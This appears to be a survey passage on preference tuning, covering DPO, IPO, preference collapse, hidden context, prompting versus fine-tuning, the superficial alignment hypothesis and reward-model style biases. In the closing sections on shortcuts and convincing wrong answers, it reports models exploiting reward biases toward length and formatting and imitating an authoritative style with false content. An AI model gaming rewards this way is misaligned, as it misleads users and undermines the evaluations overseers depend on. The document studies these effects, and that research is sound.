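An answer's reward thus depends on how much more likely it is under the trained model than under the reference model. In the Bradley–Terry formula *Z* cancels, since both answers respond to the same prompt. This gives a loss that contains only the model, the reference and the comparisons:

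$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here *d*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*), which is positive if training made answer *y* more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If the model later implies a 90 per cent chance that raters prefer the chosen answer, the pair's weight falls to 0.1, and if it implies a 10 per cent chance, the weight rises to 0.9.

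In the 60 to 40 example, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, 98 per cent at β = 0.1. The two can still differ in practice because RLHF scores new answers as the model writes them, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in a pair change relative to each other, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

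Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) describe several related methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. KTO trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO needs no reference model and adds a term to the SFT loss that favours higher odds for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average.

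These changes can affect how far a majority preference grows. IPO, which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, use for personalisation, replaces the logistic function in DPO with a squared distance, using the same *d*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\left(d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Under IPO with β = 0.1, each vote for A pulls the log-odds of A toward 5, and each vote for B pulls them toward −5. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the log-odds settle at 1, so a model that initially gave A half the time ends up giving it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under DPO. IPO also has a finite optimum when the votes are unanimous.

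### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024; *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2025) uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. A small β is one cause. In the paper's example, with β = 0.1, the model gives an answer over 99 per cent of the time if more than 70 per cent of raters prefer it.

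The starting model also biases the result, even with β = 1 and a perfect reward model. If the starting model gives A 20 per cent of the time, RLHF raises this only to 27 per cent, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. If the starting model never gives A, no reward can make it appear. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance doesn't remove this bias.

Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each of many prompts and compared their probabilities under the reference model. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. If every token had a probability of one half, an answer 20 tokens longer than another would be about a million times less likely.

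This comparison probably makes the bias look worse than it would to a user. It compares two exact strings of text, and there are far more ways to write a long answer than a short one. So a model may give long answers half the time, even though any particular one is extremely unlikely.

Their correction, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

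The solution no longer depends on the reference model, so a 60 to 40 preference between two answers produces a model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time, whichever model training starts from. Xiao and colleagues want this only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

But the reference model had also kept the text readable. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model trained only on real answers may not score gibberish low enough. One Llama 2 7B model trained this way filled a reply with the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

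Compared with standard RLHF, the compromise reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 to 41 per cent, though the reward model itself may not reflect people's preferences accurately. In one of the Llama 2 7B comparisons, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens and the measured variety of the output fell.

Another correction, by GX-Chen and colleagues, increases the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. This suits problems with several correct solutions, but it would turn a 60 to 40 preference into an even split if both answers counted as good.

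Dierking and colleagues let the developer set a target mix of perspectives and add a second KL penalty, with weight γ, for departing from it. The resulting shares lie between those of ordinary RLHF and the target:

$$\text{share}(s) \;\propto\; \text{share}_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\gamma)} \times \text{target}(s)^{\,\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where *s* is a perspective. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a target of 60 to 40, γ = 0.1 lowers A's share from 98 to 90 per cent and γ = 0.9 lowers it to 68. In a preliminary test, a practical version of the method moved a Llama 3 8B model's answers on one cultural value closer to the target while rewarding it for taking a side on another. A strong default would matter less if users could always ask for the other view, but Dierking and colleagues also found that one-sided training weakens a model's ability to follow such requests.

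### What a pooled reward leaves out

A reward gap of 0.405 means that A won 60 per cent of comparisons, but it doesn't show who the raters were or why they chose as they did. Every rater may have found the choice difficult and picked A six times in ten, or 60 raters in 100 may always want short answers while the other 40 always want long ones. Or some raters may have judged clarity and others completeness. All three cases would produce the same pooled results and therefore the same reward.

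Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting score equal to an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

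This can reverse a majority preference. Suppose that 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 per cent of the votes against either B or C, so its average is 60 per cent. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its average is 70 per cent. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B, and it implies that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, although 60 per cent prefer A. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, RLHF at β = 0.1 would make it give B about 21 times as often as A.

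Comparisons also omit how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one point for each of 80 wealthy students and raises it by 50 points for each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning the grant would raise average satisfaction by 9.2 points but lose 80 per cent of comparisons.

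Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average satisfaction from such comparisons alone, because the same votes are consistent with many different strengths of feeling. The pooled ranking agrees with the average if hidden context affects all answers in the same random way. Giving less weight to strong feelings can be an advantage, since it stops a small group with extreme views from dominating the result. But raters who understand how the votes are combined may have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under Borda count.

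Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half, 77 per cent for the harmlessness half and only 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed the mixture of standards, even though the method had no information about which standard applied to which pair.

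They also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. When another version of the new method used the low end of each answer's range of possible scores, that figure fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

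A model can learn a separate reward for each person only if the dataset identifies who gave each score, as Singh and colleagues' does. A wide range of scores alone doesn't show which people would like an answer.

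## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same examples

A developer with a few dozen good answers can paste them into every prompt or fine-tune a model on them. Published comparisons differ on which works better. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. Some studies compared models of different sizes or gave one method more examples, and at least one study fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

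A fair test gives the same base model the same examples, once in the prompt and once as training data. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a detailed test of this kind for open-ended requests, using models from 2023 and 2024.

### A short prompt against a finished assistant

Zhao and colleagues first tested URIAL, a fixed prompt by Lin and colleagues that contains three sample answers. They compared nine base models given this prompt with the versions that the models' makers had fine-tuned. Their main test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 requests, each with a follow-up, on which GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10.

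Llama 3 8B averaged 5.75 with URIAL and 7.86 after Meta's fine-tuning. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4's base model, which averaged 6.50, compared with 8.99 for the public version of GPT-4. Most of the difference came from the follow-ups.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
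| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL beat fine-tuning only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their study. On follow-up questions, it lost to fine-tuning for all nine models. But the models' makers had fine-tuned them on far more than the three examples in URIAL's prompt, so these scores don't show which method makes better use of the same data.

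Some of URIAL's success also came from settings unrelated to its examples. Lin and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling lowered the base model's score considerably but made little difference to the fine-tuned version's.

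However, MT-Bench may understate how much examples help. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 requests and corrects for answer length. On this benchmark, the same base model won 2.9 per cent of comparisons with no examples and 12.5 per cent with three.

Zhao and colleagues also removed URIAL's written rules and kept its sample answers. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, so the sample answers accounted for nearly all of the prompt's effect on this test. MT-Bench has no safety category, where the rules might matter more.

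### Wrong answers in the prompt

In classification tasks, Min and colleagues had found that random labels do little harm. Zhao and colleagues tried the equivalent with open-ended answers. They used URIAL's three examples, and then a set of six in which the other three came from a search for examples that raised MT-Bench scores. These are the first-answer scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the prompt contains | Three examples | Six examples |
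|---|---|---|
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions with answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Questions with answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.69 | 2.13 |

With three examples, the answers alone produced most of the gain, seemingly because they showed the model what an assistant's answer looks like. With six, they produced slightly less than half, so the model also used the connection between each question and its answer.

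Mismatched answers did far more damage here than random labels do in classification. A wrong label is still one of the allowed answers, but an answer about onions to a question about bread shows the model how to ignore the question. A model that continues the pattern in its prompt will therefore score badly.

Answers from the same category usually have a suitable style but the wrong content. Three examples with such answers gave the same score as no examples, while three with answers from other categories lowered the score by 2.5 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content matters and correct style matters even more. The order of the bottom rows is less certain, because Mistral's order with six examples was the reverse of Llama's. Mistral scored 5.59 when the example questions were paired with each other's answers and 1.50 when the answers came from other categories.

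The score of 7.81 is also somewhat inflated, because the search selected the extra examples using MT-Bench itself. On AlpacaEval, the same examples raised Llama's win rate only from 7.3 to 8.2 per cent.

### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

Zhao and colleagues drew random sets of examples from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 single requests with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They compared putting each set in the prompt with using it for SFT. GPT-4 models both supplied the answers and judged the results, so the scores measure human preferences only indirectly.

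Adding examples to the prompt helped up to a point between 10 and 30 examples. Llama 3.1 8B could fit more than 200 in its prompt, but its scores fell slightly after 100. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

On first answers, the number of examples at which fine-tuning became better than prompting differed greatly between the two base models, so a developer can't apply one model's threshold to another. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods were level up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning was better beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting with 20 or 30.

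The results were clearer for answers to follow-up requests, which fine-tuning improved on both models even though every training example was a single request with a single answer. Adding the same examples to the prompt made these answers worse, until they scored below those of the base model without examples. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the model copying the style of the conversations in its prompt, which all ended after one answer.

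Longer sample conversations improved the prompted models' answers to follow-up questions. When each of URIAL's examples included a follow-up, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more such examples, under a heading that separated them from the single-answer ones, raised it to 6.71. Meta's fine-tuned version scored 7.73. The best prompt for Mistral raised its score from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 for the fine-tuned version. Prompts with suitable examples therefore closed roughly half of the gap with fine-tuning, but doubling the number of additional two-part examples brought no further gain.

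The prompt's layout may explain part of the loss. URIAL presents a list of unrelated questions, each under the same heading. A user's follow-up also appears under that heading, so the model could process it as another unrelated question. The separate heading for longer conversations raised follow-up scores on both models, which fits this explanation.

The two methods also differ in how long their effects last within an answer. On 25 sample answers, Zhao and colleagues compared the token probabilities of base Mistral with those of its adapted versions. The URIAL prompt changed the first few tokens a lot and the rest hardly at all, much as Liu and colleagues found for other prompts. Fine-tuning on only three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer. This shows that the two methods changed the model's behaviour in different ways even when first-answer scores were similar, though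 it doesn't prove that the later tokens were better.

### Why learning facts can give the opposite result

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same made-up facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked what followed from them.

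One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the fine-tuning data always gave the name before the description, but the test gave the description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model got almost none of these right, because it preferred other celebrities' names that had appeared as targets in training. With the dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly all of them right.

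Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for reversed comparisons between invented creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was larger for syllogisms, where the model had to derive a third statement from two others. The most elaborate test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Prompting again did better on reversals and syllogisms, but it was barely any better on categories for which the articles gave only one fact. With a smaller Gemini model, fine-tuning did better on some of these tests, including the syllogisms.

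These experiments tested facts and relations, not preferences. When a fact is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction while answering. Fine-tuning makes certain words more likely after certain others, which doesn't necessarily make the reversed sentence more likely. The follow-ups in MT-Bench were a different problem because the prompt contained no facts to look up. The model had to keep behaving like an assistant in a conversation longer than any in its examples.

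Both results can therefore be true, and a preference may resemble either case. "This user is a lawyer and wants the exact term" is a fact that a model may have to combine with others, so the prompt seems a good place for it. Using everyday words in every answer is more like a habit, and fine-tuning may make it last longer. Neither study tested this directly.

Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure that resembles differentiation in calculus. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples and changed little as their number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B's first answers showed the same pattern in the other study.

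Lampinen and colleagues also combined prompting and fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a prompt, asked a model to write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than prompting. This takes more computation during training but leaves the final prompt short.

### Tests with more control

When the examples are facts or chat requests, it can be unclear what a model had already learned. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching 18 base models artificial languages, in which each sentence was a string of symbols that followed an invented grammar. They used the best settings for each method, such as the best number of passes through the training data, and tested whether the model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with a single error.

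Ghosh and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning did better than few-shot prompting in most models when the test strings came from the same language as the examples. Every model learned the language almost perfectly after enough fine-tuning, while few-shot performance varied widely, even between models from the same family. When the researchers changed some rules of the grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. On an ordinary English dataset, fine-tuning's advantage did carry over to changed cases, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test data before.

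These were all base models with at most 13 billion parameters. Other recent studies also used small models, so we lack matched comparisons on the strongest current models.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. They gave Qwen3 4B, a base model, four labelled examples of tasks such as judging sentiment or sorting news. Accuracy averaged 59 per cent over eleven tests with both prompting and fine-tuning, though each method beat the other by more than 20 points on at least one test. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.12 with prompting and 0.31 with fine-tuning. This gap matters most for a model meant to predict people's choices, because it needs reliable probabilities.

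The two methods also produced different internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Mishra and colleagues therefore first trained the model to reproduce, without examples in the prompt, the activations it had when the prompt included them, and then applied ordinary SFT. This raised average accuracy to 68 per cent and reduced the gap in confidence to 0.22, still well above the gap for prompting.

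Fine-tuning on a few examples can also make what a model learns depend on how those examples are laid out. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used 16 examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, got 89.3 per cent right with the examples in its prompt and between 86.5 and 88.2 per cent after four kinds of fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the test's "Input" and "Output" labels with a question and answer, prompting still scored 89 per cent, but the only fine-tuned version with a reported figure fell to 48 per cent.

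The researchers also had current frontier models edit the small model's weights directly, without any training, to reproduce the effect of the examples. The finished edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.5 per cent in the original layout and 13 per cent in the new one. When the researchers showed an editing model four layouts and told it that all four would count, the average across them rose from 32 to 78 per cent.

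The training data probably explain why this result differs from the one for the follow-ups in MT-Bench, where fine-tuning worked better with an unfamiliar format. SkillMix contains varied requests on many subjects, so its examples have little in common except that the answers are helpful. The 16 word pairs all had the same layout, so nothing in the data distinguished the task from the layout.

### When the examples are a person's choices

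When the examples are preferences rather than sample answers, the model has the added difficulty of noticing which of two answers the person chose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that read a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt and score new answers for that user. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in these comparisons, so that a user who had always picked the shorter answer now appeared to always pick the longer one. Yet 86 per cent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

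Some predictions should stay the same, since nearly everyone will prefer certain answers. But the models did use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised a model's accuracy on the training data from 48 per cent, no better than guessing, to 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the kinds of questions a user had asked before, and made little use of what the user had chosen.

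Their alternative records each choice as a small change to some of the model's weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \eta\, v\,(k_{+} - k_{-})^{\top}$$

Here *W* is a matrix of weights, *k*₊ and *k*₋ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers inside the model, *v* is a direction linked to high rewards, and *η* sets the size of the step. For a new answer represented by *k*, the update pushes the output along *v* by an amount proportional to (*k*₊ − *k*₋) · *k*. The push is positive if the new answer resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses its sign, so the model's output is more likely to depend on which answer was chosen. This method predicted choices up to 5.85 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier methods. But if the chosen answer is always shorter and plainer, the update still rewards both features.

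In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare prompting and fine-tuning directly. Two years after rating chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset, 530 participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged. The second received a description of the participant in its prompt, which contained either basic demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's earlier ratings and conversations. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the other two with DPO. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a short code for each participant.

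When participants chose the best of four first answers, they picked the individually fine-tuned model 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 per cent, the unchanged one 22.0 per cent and the prompted one 17.7 per cent. After full conversations, they rated the individually fine-tuned model 5.8 points above the unchanged one on a 100-point scale, the pooled one 4.3 points above it and the prompted one 3.6 points below it. The models ranked in the same order when participants said what they would pay for a subscription.

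Answer length explains part of this. Participants tended to choose longer answers, and first answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the unchanged model and 355 from the fine-tuned models. After adjustment for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less popular than the unchanged model in choices and rankings. The individually fine-tuned model kept a significant advantage, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

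Prompting and fine-tuning also used different information. Each prompt contained a summary of one person, which for half of the participants covered only demographics, while fine-tuning used ratings from the whole PRISM sample. Adding individual codes to the pooled training helped little, so most of fine-tuning's advantage came from other people's ratings, which the prompts did not include.

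## Whether models learn style or substance

Answer length explained part of the preference for fine-tuned models in Kirk and colleagues' study. This raises the wider question of whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or only changes how it presents the ones it has.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

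If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model style, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all read like those of a helpful assistant.

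Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57 per cent of comparisons and found LIMA's at least as good in the other 43 per cent. Against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, LIMA's answer was at least as good 65 per cent of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. But the workers judged only which answer was better overall, so the comparison couldn't show whether LIMA came close to the other systems in ability or only in style.

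The hypothesis has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, so a little extra information is enough for good performance on many tasks. This would be false if most useful tasks still needed huge amounts of fine-tuning data. The strong version is that fine-tuning changes only the style of a model's answers. This would be false if a model kept getting more answers right after its format had stopped improving. Lin and colleagues found that base and post-trained models differ mostly in stylistic tokens, which fits both versions.

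### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 held-out prompts. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

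The models had learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. As a benchmark, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the same prompts again and compared the two sets of answers.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA before fine-tuning | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
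| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

This training didn't improve factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the fall may be due to format, because the test credits only exact matches and the training data consisted of conversational answers. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test raised the score to 27 per cent, but part of that gain may also be due to format.

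A rater could easily miss the problem. When asked how "actor-critic" learning improves on an older algorithm, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. The model had copied the style of an answer, when people presumably wanted an accurate one. It had also learned to decline toxic requests as ChatGPT does, and for those requests a change in style may be most of what a developer wants.

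Larger base models improved accuracy far more than additional ChatGPT answers did. This suggests that the abilities came from pretraining, which supports the weak reading.

### What fine-tuning adds beyond format

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is style. A model's last layer converts its internal state into token probabilities. They trained only this layer of two base Llama 2 models to imitate the probabilities of the post-trained versions. This reproduced all of post-training's gains in safety, 78 per cent of its gain in truthfulness and 58 per cent in mathematics.

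In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out $204, $160 and $330 correctly, but added them up to $894. The post-trained model got the right total, $694. Writing out the steps is a matter of style, but it also brought the model much closer to the answer, so style and ability are hard to separate cleanly.

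Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the strong reading more directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on growing numbers of school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples but, contrary to the strong reading, reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

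They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two versions' answers under LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA version 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics version 0.24 per cent of the time. On questions that required combining two facts, however, it preferred the specialised version, which was also more accurate, to the more conversational LIMA version by 57 to 20 per cent.

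Fine-tuning also affected how well a model used new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended, such as which singer had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. They asked questions that needed one more step, such as who that singer's father was. With the news item in the prompt, the base model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, while a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71 per cent correctly. But the base model also missed half of the direct questions, whose answers were in the prompt, so some of this difference probably comes from learning to answer questions at all.

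Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a precise version of the weak reading. They define the complexity of a task *T* as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ on it. When the program can use a model with weights θ, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

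The program *P* may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the weights, so all three methods of adapting a model can be compared by the length of *P*. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one with a pretrained model.

On school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. Without help, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6 per cent. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent. Pretraining was essential: a smaller Olmo model reached 67.6 per cent when pretrained, but never more than 1.1 per cent with random weights.

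Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a model can reach a high score with very little information and still need far more to reach the highest possible score. This defends only the weak reading. In their own experiments, post-training raised the best mathematics score they could get with a three-billion-parameter model from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, though the post-training data included training problems from the same benchmark, which may explain some of the rise.

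Their definition of "superficial" also has little to do with style, because it depends on how much information it takes to describe a change. A change that takes little information to describe is superficial even if it has a large effect on the answers. For example, a short prompt can make a model reason step by step, and the measured length doesn't include the work of finding that prompt.

### Skills the base model rarely uses

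Format explains part of the gain even from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which should improve substance because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught small models to lay out their answers properly. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent on a measure that was lenient about format, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning.

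The same study examined 29 problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. When the base model had 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the trained model does better with few attempts and the base model often catches up with many.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

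$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A researcher could therefore say that the model already had the ability before further training. But someone who asks only once has a 95 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer, so training that raises the success rate to 90 per cent changes much more than style.

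Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it refined patterns of mathematical reasoning from pretraining but produced no new ones. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites work in which trained models found solutions absent from the base model's answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a similar result for agents, which act over several steps. Even if such training creates no new abilities, it changes more than style, because a model that uses an old skill more reliably gets more answers right.

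### Length and format as shortcuts

Preference optimisation depends on which answers people choose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Even when less than 1 per cent of the training data favoured a format, the reward model acquired a significant bias towards it. Best-of-*N* sampling and DPO could then exploit the bias, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer.

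Longer answers often contain more information, so a fair test of length bias has to hold quality constant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. A language model expanded correct answers to 477 words on average. An older reward model scored the long versions higher than the short ones, while some newer reward models overcorrected and scored them lower.

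Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models favoured vague answers and jargon-heavy answers much more than people did, with a measured mismatch of over 50 per cent for each feature. The preference for jargon was therefore a shortcut that the models had learned. The models also favoured agreeable answers, but about as strongly as people do, so that preference reproduced a human one.

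Style is also associated with how people vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote between two anonymous answers. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the site's ranking for length and formatting, the order of the models changed. *RSI Arena* (2026) fitted a similar model to 795 votes and found weights of 0.29 for list items, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length, but no effect for headers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed a French government-backed arena and found that bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning.

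Statistical adjustments like these can't show why users liked an answer. Models that get more facts right may also write longer answers, so adjusting for length would remove some of the credit for accuracy. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) give the same caution in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* about adjusting for a positive tone, which may correlate with quality.

Removing the effect of length from the reward can also worsen the match with human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an earlier experiment with two such corrections. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction, notes that people often want more detail. A reward model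 that ignores length would fail these users, just as one that always rewards length would fail users who want short answers.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

If raters reward confident, well-organised text, a model that learns to write it will match the measured preference and win more often, but its win rate doesn't show whether its answers became more accurate. Across ten models in *RSI Arena*, user ratings correlated at 0.95 with a benchmark in which a language model judges chat answers, but at 0.10 and −0.30 with two mathematics competitions. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but *Style Outweighs Substance* likewise found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of performance.

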